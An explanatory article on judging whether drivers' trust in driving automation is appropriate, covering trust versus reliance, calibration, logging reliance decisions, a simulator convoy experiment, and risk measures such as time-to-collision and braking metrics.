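# Estimating momentary risk and automation performance to judge whether trust in automation is appropriate

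## What makes trust in automation appropriate

Researchers who study trust in automation ask whether people count too much or too little on machines that do part of their work. In driving, the machine is a system that steers, or maintains the car's speed and following distance, while a person sits behind the wheel and can switch it on or off. Whether that person's trust is appropriate depends on what the system can do on the stretch of road ahead, so observing the driver alone is not enough to judge it.

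Two hypothetical drivers make the same 60-minute trip in the same model of car. For 48 minutes, the road is straight, dry and nearly empty. The other 12 minutes include sharp bends, gusts of wind and pedestrians stepping off the kerb, all of which the automation handles worse than either driver would. Driver A uses the automation for the 48 easy minutes and steers by hand for the rest. Driver B steers by hand for 12 of the easy minutes and uses the automation for the rest, including the hazards. Both use the automation for 80% of the trip, but only A relies on it well, so a log of total use alone would not distinguish them.

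### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Most of the field's vocabulary goes back to the review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes that review as the most cited work on the subject. The definition includes some notion of risk, because trust isn't needed when the outcome is certain or nothing is at stake.

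Reliance is the observable behaviour of letting the automation do the task. Lee and See distinguished it from trust using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver believes that the car brakes smoothly in queues, feels comfortable leaving the braking to it, and intends to switch the system on at the next jam. The driver may still not use it, because they are too busy to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A tired driver may also leave the automation on to save effort without trusting it much, so reliance is weak evidence of trust.

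Reliance is easier to measure than trust. As Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles*, researchers can observe what a driver does but can't observe trust directly. Trust and behavior aren't always correlated, however. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, list several driving studies that found a correlation between reported trust and how much drivers monitored the road, and others that found none.

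Drivers can also rely on automation to different degrees. A driver can leave the automation on with both hands near the wheel and eyes on the road, or leave it on and watch a video. How much reliance is acceptable depends on the role that the system's design gives the driver, which is usually described using the levels of driving automation from SAE, an engineering standards body. According to *Levels of Automation*, a chart published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 1 system provides continuous help with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system helps with both. At either level, the driver is fully responsible and must monitor the road at all times. At Level 3, the system handles all aspects of driving, and the driver may do something else but must be available to take over on request.

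SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so a car may pass through several levels in one trip. It also defines the driver's role by the feature's design, not by what the driver does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that holds a set distance from the car in front) still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Both details affect how one interprets a record of driver behaviour. Looking at a phone for ten seconds is already too much reliance at Level 2 but may be appropriate at Level 3, where the mistake to look for is failing to respond when the system requests a takeover.

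### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is over-trust, and trust that falls short of them is under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust". They linked over-trust to misuse of automation and under-trust to disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

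A person's trust in a system can be correct on average but wrong in nearly every situation. Suppose that a lane-keeping system gets safely through 98% of bends in dry weather and 70% in heavy rain, and that a driver meets both equally often. Suppose also that the driver's trust can be expressed as an expected success rate, which is a simplification because trust is an attitude rather than a forecast. If the driver expects 85% in the dry and 83% in the rain, the average expectation matches the true average of 84%. But the driver under-trusts the system by 13 percentage points in the dry and over-trusts it by 13 in the rain, where a wrong expectation is more dangerous.

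This driver's trust has poor resolution. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; when it is poor, a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. Here, the system's capability differs by 28 points, but the driver's expectations differ by 2 points.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a driver judges each function separately and may trust the car to keep its distance while doubting that it can hold a lane with worn-away markings. With high temporal specificity, trust follows capability from moment to moment, falling when the car enters a snow shower and recovering when it leaves. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only the system's long-run performance. Temporal specificity matters most for a method that judges single moments, because the decision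 to leave the automation on concerns the next few seconds of road.

Long experience with automation does not guarantee appropriate trust. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations encountered, not by kilometres driven, since someone who has watched the car take wide motorway curves a thousand times has learned only about wide motorway curves. They describe an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Their trust scores climbed steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Meanwhile, they tended to forget limitations that they had read about but never met on the road, so trust can stay stable while knowledge of where the system fails shrinks.

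### Why questionnaires, usage rates and accuracy are not enough

A questionnaire may well be the best instrument available for measuring trust as an attitude. Ebinger and colleagues, for example, asked drivers eight times per drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", on a scale from 1 to 7. But we can't judge whether a 5 is too high without knowing what the system could do at that moment, and even then there is no way to convert success rates into points on the scale.

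Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and found that researchers most often tested whether people gave higher trust ratings to a more reliable system than to a less reliable one. If people did, the researchers concluded that trust was calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this measure is only relative. If people give a 6 to a system that is right 90% of the time and a 5 to one that is right 60% of the time, they have ranked the systems correctly, but the 5 may still be far too high. Correlating ratings with reliability across many levels helps a little, but ratings that are uniformly too high can still correlate perfectly.

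Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not help either, because those who over-trust a system probably feel that it has earned their trust. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 users of AI systems in South Korea this question. Those who reported that their trust matched the system's performance also reported relying on it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.60). However, Rehman had no independent measure of how the systems performed, and states that the results do not establish that anyone's reliance was appropriate.

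The percentage of time with the automation on has the opposite weakness. It is objective, but it doesn't show when the automation was on. Driver B over-relied for twelve minutes and, if the automation drives at least as well as a person on an empty straight, gained nothing by steering for another twelve. Those two stretches cancel out in the percentage, so B's figure is the same as A's. No percentage is correct in general either, since the right figure would be 100% if the automation were better than the driver everywhere and 0% if it were worse everywhere.

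A count of how often someone relies on automation can indicate whether their trust is appropriate once there is an ideal count to compare it with. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles. They could check each image themselves or pass it to an automated aid, and were scored on both speed and accuracy. Because the experimenters had set the aid's reliability, they could work out how many images a person should delegate. Delegating 18 could then count as over-trust and delegating only 10 as under-trust. Such an ideal is harder to work out for road driving, where minutes are not interchangeable in the way that images may be.

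Accuracy alone does not show whether a person relies on automation appropriately. The automation's own accuracy does not measure anything about the person. The joint accuracy of human and machine depends on how good each is and how well the human chooses between them, and a single number cannot separate these factors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people who receive advice from AI. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, because a person who accepts everything a highly accurate system recommends will score well without having judged any of it. Some researchers instead ask whether the joint result beats the human alone, an approach that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as bypassing over-reliance and under-reliance. This comparison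 is a sensible test of whether to introduce a system, but a driver who never switches the automation off may make fewer errors than a manual driver over the whole trip and still over-rely on it at every sharp bend.

All these measures lack an independent standard of what the person should have done. Studies of AI advice supply one by using questions whose answers the experimenter knows and having participants answer before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the cases where only the person's first answer or only the advice was right and sorts them into four outcomes. If the person was right and the advice wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and refusing to switch is a failure to use good advice.

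Drivers give no such first answer. When the automation steers through a bend, nobody sees how the driver would have steered through it. Most poor decisions end without a crash, so they can rarely be identified from their outcomes. The standard for appropriate trust therefore has to come from estimates of momentary risk and automation performance.

Walker and colleagues hold that assessing the balance between trust and capability gives more insight into how, why and when people use automation than measuring it objectively does. They are probably right about the "why". But in their own examples, they call a driver well calibrated for getting ready to take over when a takeover request is likely, and poorly calibrated for distrusting a car that drives safely and legally. Both judgments depend on how the car behaves, which someone has to establish.

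### The four quantities

To judge a reliance decision one needs four things, roughly in this order:

1. Reliance: a record, moment by moment, of whether the automation was on and, where possible, whether the driver was watching the road.
2. Momentary risk: an estimate of how dangerous each of those moments was. The international standard ISO 12100 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and an estimate for driving has to draw both from things one can observe, such as distance, speed, wind or a pedestrian at the roadside.
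3. Automation performance: how often, and how badly, the automation goes wrong in that kind of situation.
4. Manual performance: the same score, on the same scale, for the human driver in the same kind of situation.

Reliance comes first because it determines which decisions to judge. Risk comes before the two performance scores because those scores need to be sorted by situation; an average over the whole trip would hide Driver B's twelve bad minutes among forty-eight easy ones. Risk and performance also have to stay separate. Automation that wanders within its lane is performing poorly in any situation, but the wandering poses little danger on an empty road and could kill someone beside a cyclist.

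People tend to forget manual performance. Leaving the automation on in a gust isn't necessarily a mistake even if it handles gusts badly, since the driver might handle them worse. Comparing the expected losses to find the better option requires performance scores for both the automation and the driver.

Sorting by situation is difficult because, as Walker and colleagues note, there is no agreement on what counts as one situation from the driver's point of view, when it begins and ends, or when two situations are similar enough to treat as the same. An analyst has to choose the features that define a situation, and that choice can change whether a decision is judged good or bad.

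In *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations*, Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues (2016) applied the idea in a simulator experiment in which drivers followed a lead vehicle and could engage an automated assistant. They looked for features of the course that correlated with drivers switching the assistant on or off. They then estimated momentary risk and agent performance as functions of such features, and used the estimates to identify behaviour that "potentially" indicated inappropriate trust. That caution is justified because the estimates help to judge whether a decision was good, and inferring misplaced trust from a bad decision is a further step.

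## Recording when a driver relies on the automation

The simplest record of reliance is a list of the times at which the automation went on or off. Judging a driver's decisions also requires a record of why it went off, because this can happen without the driver deciding anything. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, used a simulated car whose automation the driver could switch off by pressing a button, braking or turning the wheel. In some drives, it also switched off automatically four seconds after a takeover request. A log should also show when the automation was unavailable (in that car, at very low speeds), so that manual driving at those times isn't counted as a decision not to use it.

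A useful log therefore records at every time step whether the automation was available, whether it was on, and who or what last changed its state. It must use the same clock as the record of speed, position, wind and traffic. If the two records are out of sync by two seconds, a driver who disengaged the automation just before a gust may appear to have done so because of it.

### Cutting the record into decisions

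Engagements and disengagements are easy to find in a log. But most of the time drivers do not switch the automation on or off, and their worst decision of a trip may be to leave it on while a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, use the term "interaction decision" for the choice that comes before any deliberate interaction with automation. In the research they review on systems with alarms, "reliance" means only that the person accepts, often tacitly, that all is well when no alarm sounds. That is a good reason to count inaction as reliance. But Drnec and colleagues also hold that a decision needs a prompt, such as an alert, a change in the surroundings or a feeling that one is doing the wrong thing. On that view, a driver who fails to brake because they never noticed a pedestrian has not made an interaction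 decision.

Whether the driver noticed the pedestrian has little bearing on whether the reliance was appropriate, because either way the automation was on, the pedestrian was in the road, and the driver could have taken over. It matters much more for explaining why the driver relied on the automation, since failing to notice a hazard is different from trusting the car to handle it.

The log can be divided into windows around events. *Analysis of Facial Expressions* (Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues, 2020) used ten-second windows centred on the moments when drivers handed control to an automated assistant, took it back or made a driving error. This suits the study's purpose, which was to see how drivers' faces reacted to these events. As a sample of reliance decisions, however, the windows over-represent changes of control and driving errors. Driver B, who left the automation on through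 twelve minutes of bends, gusts and pedestrians, would not appear in the sample during that time unless a driving error occurred.

The alternative is to divide the whole trip into equal windows of, say, one second and treat each as a decision to have the automation on or off. This leaves nothing out and suits the data because, as Walker and colleagues note, a situation is relatively easy to define for a machine by the range of its sensors and how often they update. But a driver who doesn't touch the controls for two minutes is then counted as making 120 decisions. Neighbouring seconds are nearly identical, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be far too confident in the results. Longer windows reduce the duplication but mix different situations together, so a ten-second window with two seconds of gust and eight of calm will look fairly safe.

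The choice of unit can change whether a driver's reliance is judged appropriate. Suppose a 12-minute drive contains 20 separate eight-second hazards. The driver switches the automation on or off six times, sensibly each time, but leaves it on through five hazards that the driver would handle better. The driver otherwise relies on it well.

| Unit | Decisions | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
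| Each switch | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Each second | 720 | 40 | 5.6% |
| Each hazard | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The 25% is probably the most informative figure, because it covers the occasions when the choice mattered most. To calculate it, the analyst has to define hazards by what happens on the road, regardless of what the driver does. This is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter scripts the hazards, but harder in traffic. Each unit should also begin early enough for the driver to act, because one that begins when the pedestrian is half a second away tests reflexes. Calm stretches need their own units too, because counting only hazards would miss a driver who needlessly steers by hand between them.

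### The leader-follower experiment

Gremillion and colleagues were the first to analyse the US Army's leader-follower experiment, and several later papers use the same data. Drivers sat at a full set of controls in front of three screens, on a motion platform that could shift along and rotate about all three axes. They followed a lead vehicle around a closed two-lane circuit, and had to stay in their lane and between 5 and 20 metres behind the leader. A drive took about 12 minutes.

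Each driver completed five drives. The first was manual. In two others, the assistant controlled the car's speed to keep the right distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver steered. In the remaining two, the assistant controlled both speed and steering. Each type of assistant had a high-reliability and a low-reliability version. The low-reliability version strayed more from the correct distance or lane position and could be slow to return to it after a disturbance. Drivers knew which type of assistant they had but not how reliable it was.

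The disturbances made the task difficult. The lead vehicle changed speed, so the driver or the assistant had to brake or accelerate. Gusts of wind pushed the car sideways. Some pedestrians stood at the roadside and others walked into the road. The driver had to classify each one by pressing a button, which made the pedestrian disappear. There was also other traffic.

Drivers could see their score throughout. It worked as follows:

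| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 500 |
| Leaving the lane or the permitted following distance | −2 |
| Wrong or missed button press for a pedestrian | −5 |
| Collision with a vehicle | −50 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | −100 |
| Completing the course | up to +100, spread evenly over the course |

The highest possible score was therefore 600. According to Neubauer and colleagues, a deviation from the lane or following distance had to last more than three seconds to count as a violation.

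This task suits the method because the experimenters did not tell drivers when to use the assistant, and encouraged them to decide for themselves whether it would help. If drivers are ordered to keep the automation on, their switching reflects obedience more than their own judgment.

Every error also carried a points penalty, on the same scale whether the driver or the automation made it. A collision with a pedestrian carried the same penalty as fifty lane deviations. That ratio is arbitrary, but drivers could see it applied, and their pay depended partly on the score. An analyst can therefore ask whether a driver's choices served the driver's actual goal. Researchers have since used the same points to compute relative risk.

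The manual drive may understate how well people could drive by hand later on, because it came first, as practice, and its score didn't affect pay. Drivers only lost points for hitting a simulated pedestrian, so they may have taken chances that they wouldn't take on a real road. The sample was also small. The experimenters recruited 24 people aged 18 to 65, Neubauer and colleagues had complete data for 19 of them, and the later analyses of reliance cover 16.

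### Cumulative and instant reliance

Researchers have usually summarised reliance as a single percentage per trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, turn it into a quantity that changes during the drive. Suppose that by time *t* the driver has engaged the automation *k* times, starting at s₁, s₂, … sₖ and ending at e₁, e₂, … eₖ. Cumulative reliance is the fraction of the drive so far with the automation on:

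R(t) = [(e₁ − s₁) + (e₂ − s₂) + … + (eₖ − sₖ)] / t

Instant reliance depends only on the present or most recent engagement. While the automation is on, it equals 1. Once the driver switches to manual, it is the length of the last engagement divided by the time since that engagement began:

I(t) = (eₖ − sₖ) / (t − sₖ)

If a driver has the automation on from 0 to 60 seconds and again from 90 to 150 seconds, then at 200 seconds it has been on for 120 seconds in all, and cumulative reliance is 120/200, or 0.60. The last engagement lasted 60 seconds and began 110 seconds ago, so instant reliance is 60/110, or 0.55.

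The printed formulas leave out some cases that a program must handle. The cumulative formula counts only completed engagements, so at 120 seconds, halfway through the second engagement, it gives 60/120, or 0.50, although the automation has been on for 90 seconds. The sensible fix is to count the current engagement up to the present, which gives 0.75. The instant formula is printed only for manual stretches that end in another engagement, but it also works after the last engagement, as in the example at 200 seconds. It has no value before the first engagement, where zero is the natural choice.

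Both quantities depend on earlier driving, which limits their use for judging single decisions. A driver whose cumulative reliance is 0.80 after ten minutes and who then steers by hand through a 30-second hazard ends up at 0.76. That may have been the driver's best decision of the drive, but it barely changes the value. Instant reliance responds immediately, but how fast it falls depends on how long the automation had been on. It takes ten seconds to halve after a ten-second engagement and five minutes after a five-minute one, though the driver is steering by hand in both cases. The on/off log is still better for judging a particular moment. The two formulas are more useful for showing how a driver's habits develop over a drive, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also place reliance on a slower timescale than the decisions that produce it.

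### How much the drivers relied on the assistant

At the end of the drive, mean cumulative reliance across the 16 drivers was 0.77 with the high-reliability speed assistant and 0.68 with the high-reliability full assistant. With the low-reliability versions, it was 0.43 for the speed assistant and 0.32 for the full assistant. Reliability therefore made much more difference than the type of assistant. Mean reliance was lower by 0.34 with the less reliable speed assistant and by 0.36 with the less reliable full assistant, whereas adding steering lowered it by only about 0.10. Perhaps drivers expected to lose fewer points with an assistant that controlled only speed.

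Drivers needed some time to tell good automation from bad. In all four conditions, average cumulative reliance rose quickly for about 50 seconds, and until then it was slightly higher with the low-reliability versions. After that, it fell steadily only with the low-reliability versions, although reliance on the good full assistant slipped towards the end. Nobody had told the drivers how reliable the assistant was, so they presumably found out by watching it make mistakes. They may have started to react before 50 seconds, since cumulative reliance lags behind behaviour. Use of the worse assistant must have dropped below use of the better one before the cumulative curves could cross at 50 seconds.

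The averages hide large differences between drivers. The later analyses sorted drivers by their final scores: two scored below 300 in all five drives, three scored above 400 in all five, and the other eleven formed a middle group. Their mean reliance at the end of each drive was as follows:

| Group | Speed, high | Speed, low | Full, high | Full, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores (2 drivers) | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
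| Middle (11 drivers) | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| High scores (3 drivers) | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The high scorers relied more on the speed assistant than on the full one, while the low scorers did the reverse. The low scorers used the unreliable full assistant for more than half the drive, and the high scorers used it for less than a fifth. In every condition except the reliable full assistant, the high scorers also switched more often and kept the assistant on for shorter stretches. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making*, had already found this pattern when comparing the two best drivers with the two worst. The worst drivers stayed with the automation, or with their own driving, for long periods, while the best used the automation briefly and consistently throughout.

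Groups of two and three drivers are far too small to show that good drivers use automation tactically and bad drivers depend on it. The two low scorers averaged 0.55 with the unreliable full assistant, with a spread of ±0.35, so their figures differed by about half the drive or more. The comparison is also partly circular, because the drivers were sorted by scores from the same drives in which their reliance was measured, and relying on a bad assistant lowers the score.

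Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that the low scorers over-relied on the automation. They also scored below 300 in the manual drive, so even a mediocre assistant may have driven better than they did.

### When the automation stays on

Outside such an experiment, a driver who has doubts about the automation often leaves it on and watches it more closely, which an on/off log doesn't record. Ebinger and colleagues therefore treated use and monitoring as separate forms of reliance. They recorded when drivers took over, and they used an eye tracker to measure how much of the time drivers monitored the drive.

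Whether the driver is monitoring the automation also affects how dangerous it is to leave it on. A driver who is watching can correct a drift towards the next lane that a driver looking at a phone may not notice. Where the driver's job is to supervise, the record should cover gaze, hands, any secondary task and signs of readiness to take over.

The gaze log has to include the length of each glance away as well as the share of time spent looking at the road. A driver who looks away for nine seconds out of thirty may do so in eighteen half-second glances or in one long look, and only the long look leaves time for a hazard to develop unseen. The system in the study by Nkusi and colleagues warned drivers who looked away from the centre of the road for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds in total within any thirty. These limits came from a United Nations regulation and a European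 safety-rating protocol.

Their study illustrates how gaze can measure reliance. In two simulator experiments, 45 people drove a 25-minute urban commuting route five times, with a day or two between drives. The car had Level 2 automation, so drivers had to supervise it but could take their hands off the wheel. The experimenters asked them to keep the automation on as far as possible and switch it off only if they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, so usage rate would have been a poor measure of reliance. Drivers also had a tablet with a quiz, a radio and videos within reach, and the experimenters asked them to behave naturally, as if driving home after a busy day.

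In the first experiment, the automation handled the normal route without trouble. In the second, it sometimes reached a limit, announced it and handed control back to the driver. Nkusi and colleagues found that repeated use and these limits affected both trust and single long glances away from the road, and concluded that running into limits helps to sustain monitoring. Different people took part in the two experiments, so some of the difference in results could come from the samples. If the car warns drivers whenever they look away for more than five seconds, the gaze record also reflects these warnings, not only the drivers' willingness to rely on the automation. An analyst should log every warning and check whether the driver looked back before or after it.

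Drivers' hands are easier to film than their eyes, but harder to interpret. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues coded the hand positions of 25 drivers at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after it. Their five-level scale ran from both hands resting off the wheel to at least one hand at the top of it. Hands moved up the wheel as the hazard approached, though the effect was tiny. Drivers in the Level 2 group also held their hands higher than those in the Level 3 group, which Petkac and colleagues interpreted as lower trust. But the simulator behaved identically for both groups, and only the instructions differed. The Level 2 group may have held their hands higher simply because the experimenters had told them to keep their hands on the wheel.

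Logging a driver only as "distracted" omits the secondary task, which matters because some tasks interfere with supervision more than others. Listening to the radio leaves the driver's eyes and hands free, while a quiz on a tablet occupies both.

Readiness to take over is the hardest of these to record, because posture and gaze are only indirect signs of it. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else. Researchers can time the first steering or braking input after a takeover request, but the request itself alerts the driver. A silent failure is a tougher test, because the driver has to notice it unaided. Nkusi and colleagues included failures in which the automation appeared active but gave no warning and did not respond properly to the road. Even with a monitoring system that met current standards, they found enough critical responses to these failures to call the drivers'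 behaviour "alarming".

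## Computing risk from distances and speeds

A log can record that the automation was on when the car ahead braked, but not how dangerous that moment was. Crashes are too rare for counting them to be useful, so traffic researchers use surrogate safety measures as proxies for crash risk. The simplest need only the positions and speeds of the road users. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) reviews 43 such measures and recommends using several together, because each captures only part of the danger.

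Three situations on a straight, dry road show how the measures differ. In each, a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind another.

- **Gentle approach:** the lead car is 25 m ahead and doing 20 m/s.
- **Fast approach:** the lead car is 25 m ahead and doing 10 m/s.
- **Close following:** the lead car is 10 m ahead and also doing 25 m/s. Drivers in the leader-follower experiment had to keep about this distance.

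### Time-to-collision and headway

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the most widely used measure. For one car following another, the formula is:

TTC = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

This gives 25/5, or 5 s, in the gentle approach and 25/15, or 1.7 s, in the fast one. If the follower is not gaining on the leader, TTC is infinite.

The gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. If a log records the centres of the cars, the analyst must subtract half the length of each. For two 4.5 m cars, skipping this would raise TTC in the fast approach from 1.7 s to 2.0 s. The sign of the speed difference also matters. The formula in *PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026), a system for monitoring road junctions, uses the absolute difference, which would give a finite TTC even when the leader is pulling away.

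*Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula follows from assuming that both cars keep their direction and speed. The assumption of constant speed is a weakness when one car closely follows another at the same speed, because TTC is then infinite even though the follower would have very little time to respond if the lead car braked.

Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, or how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current position. It is 0.4 s in close following, correctly indicating danger. But it is 1 s in both the gentle and the fast approach because it does not depend on the leader's speed. Headway therefore describes how much margin the follower has if something unexpected happens, while TTC describes how quickly that margin is shrinking. Westhofen and colleagues note that several countries use headway to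 recommend following distances and to set fines.

### How hard and how soon to brake

Two situations with the same TTC can demand very different responses. With a TTC of 2 s, a follower closing at 4 m/s can avoid a crash by braking at 1 m/s², while one closing at 20 m/s has to brake at 5 m/s². Required deceleration captures this difference. If the leader holds its speed and the follower brakes immediately and steadily, the formula is:

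required deceleration = (speed difference)² / (2 × gap)

The result is 0.5 m/s² (light braking) in the gentle approach and 4.5 m/s² (hard braking) in the fast approach. In close following it is zero, so, like TTC, it does not reflect the danger.

The road determines whether 4.5 m/s² is achievable. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the available deceleration. If the dry road allows 8 m/s², the brake threat number for the fast approach is 0.56. If rain cuts the available deceleration to 4 m/s², the number rises to 1.1. Above 1, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. TTC is 1.7 s on either surface because it does not account for the available deceleration.

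Time-to-brake is the longest the follower can wait before braking at full force and still avoid a crash:

time-to-brake = TTC − speed difference / (2 × available deceleration)

The second term is the last moment to brake, counted back from the collision. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives the same expression but writes the available deceleration as tyre friction times gravity. In the fast approach on a dry road, the last moment comes 0.9 s before impact, which leaves 0.7 s to spare. A driver who needs one second to react is already too late, although the required deceleration still looks manageable. *AuthSim* (2025) instead describes time-to-brake as the time the follower needs to slow to the leader's speed, which would be 1.9 s here.

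A car can also avoid a crash by swerving. One that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² takes about 0.7 s to move 2 m to the side, so in the fast approach it could still swerve after it was too late to brake. Westhofen and colleagues point out that human drivers seldom swerve at the last second, whereas an automated vehicle might. When time-to-brake reaches zero, a crash is therefore more likely with a human driver than with an automated one.

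### When the car ahead changes speed

One remedy for TTC's constant-speed assumption is to include acceleration. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), TTC is the earliest time *t* at which the predicted gap reaches zero:

gap − (speed difference × *t*) − ½ × (acceleration difference × *t*²) = 0

Both differences are the follower's value minus the leader's. Suppose a car is following another closely when the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s². The acceleration difference is 8 m/s², and the formula immediately gives a TTC of 1.6 s. Ordinary TTC is still infinite at that instant. Half a second later, it is 2.3 s, although the cars are 1.1 s from colliding.

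This version treats a light tap on the brakes as if it will continue indefinitely, and if the program doesn't hold a stopped car's speed at zero, it will predict that a braking car reverses after stopping. Measured acceleration is also noisier than measured speed. The most serious problem is that the value is still infinite until the lead car starts braking, and by then a driver may have no time to take over.

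A stopping test covers that case by assuming that the leader might brake at any moment. Li and colleagues derive it for a leader that brakes as hard as it can and a follower that brakes equally hard after a delay. The distance left between the cars once both have stopped is:

stopping margin = gap + leader's braking distance − follower's braking distance − (follower's speed × delay)

A negative margin means a collision. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. In close following, the two cars' braking distances are equal and cancel out. With a one-second delay, the margin is the 10 m gap minus the 25 m the follower travels before braking, or −15 m. The follower hits the leader 1.75 s after the leader starts braking.

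The table compares the measures, with 8 m/s² of braking available to both cars.

| Measure | Gentle approach | Fast approach | Close following |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 5 s | 1.7 s | infinite |
| Time headway | 1 s | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 0 |
| Time-to-brake | 4.7 s | 0.7 s | infinite |
| Stopping margin, 1 s delay | −14 m | −33 m | −15 m |

The stopping margin is negative even in the gentle approach. When both cars have the same speed and brakes, the follower fails the test whenever headway is shorter than the reaction time. A driver who follows at 0.9 s for an hour would fail it the entire time, even if the leader never braked. The test identifies situations with no room for error well, but it is of little use for predicting whether something is about to go wrong.

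More cautious measures allow for anything each road user could physically do. They miss very little but raise many false alarms. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a measure of this type stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

### Hazards from the side

The formulas so far apply to cars in the same lane. If a car in the next lane drifts across, ordinary TTC has nothing to report until it is directly ahead. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) uses a two-dimensional version, which adds a sideways TTC:

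sideways TTC = (sideways distance between centrelines − car width) / sideways closing speed

Suppose two cars 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long are travelling side by side at the same speed, with their centrelines 3.5 m apart and one front bumper 2 m ahead of the other. If one car drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, the sideways TTC is 1.7 s. The cars will still overlap lengthwise at that time, because the 2 m offset is less than a car's length, so the formula predicts a sideswipe. The analyst also computes the lengthwise TTC, checks whether the cars will overlap sideways at that time, and takes the smaller value.

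This version assumes that both vehicles point the same way. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for differences in heading and extends the formula to lorries with trailers. In 30 simulated collisions where a lorry cut in front of a car, the new measures identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, against 7 for the older formula. The improvement is probably smaller for two ordinary cars, since much of the difficulty in these cases comes from the trailer.

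Even in critical moments, the number of dimensions used to compute TTC can change the risk estimate. Li and colleagues compared one-dimensional TTC with a version that allowed for slopes and curves, and found errors of about 20% when TTC was below 1.5 s and up to 300% above that. A 20% error is enough to move a TTC of 1.4 s across a 1.5 s threshold.

At crossings, a near miss often has an infinite TTC because the road users' paths cross but the road users do not arrive together. If a pedestrian will leave the car's path in 2.0 s and the car will arrive in 2.8 s, they will miss each other by only 0.8 s. Bang and colleagues call this interval the predicted post-encroachment time and set it to zero if the two would be in the same place at once. *EPSM* (2025) instead supplements TTC with the time and distance of the closest approach.

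Pedestrians are a particular problem for TTC because they can stop or turn at any moment. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested TTC on simulated traffic. Of the pedestrians it marked as critical, 99% were critical, but it found only 3% of all critical pedestrians. The low detection rate may be partly due to a broad definition of "critical", since one of the two labelling methods counts any pedestrian who could reach the car's path, however unlikely that is. Even so, TTC alone is a poor choice for a study in which pedestrians step into the road.

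A car can also be at risk with no other road users nearby, for example when a gust pushes it sideways. Time to lane crossing is the distance to the lane marking divided by the car's speed toward it. A car travelling at 25 m/s and pointing one degree off the lane's direction moves sideways at 0.44 m/s. If its front wheel is 0.5 m from the line, it will cross in 1.1 s. *A Learning-Based Approach for Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2017) describes this simple ratio as adequate on roads with little curvature.

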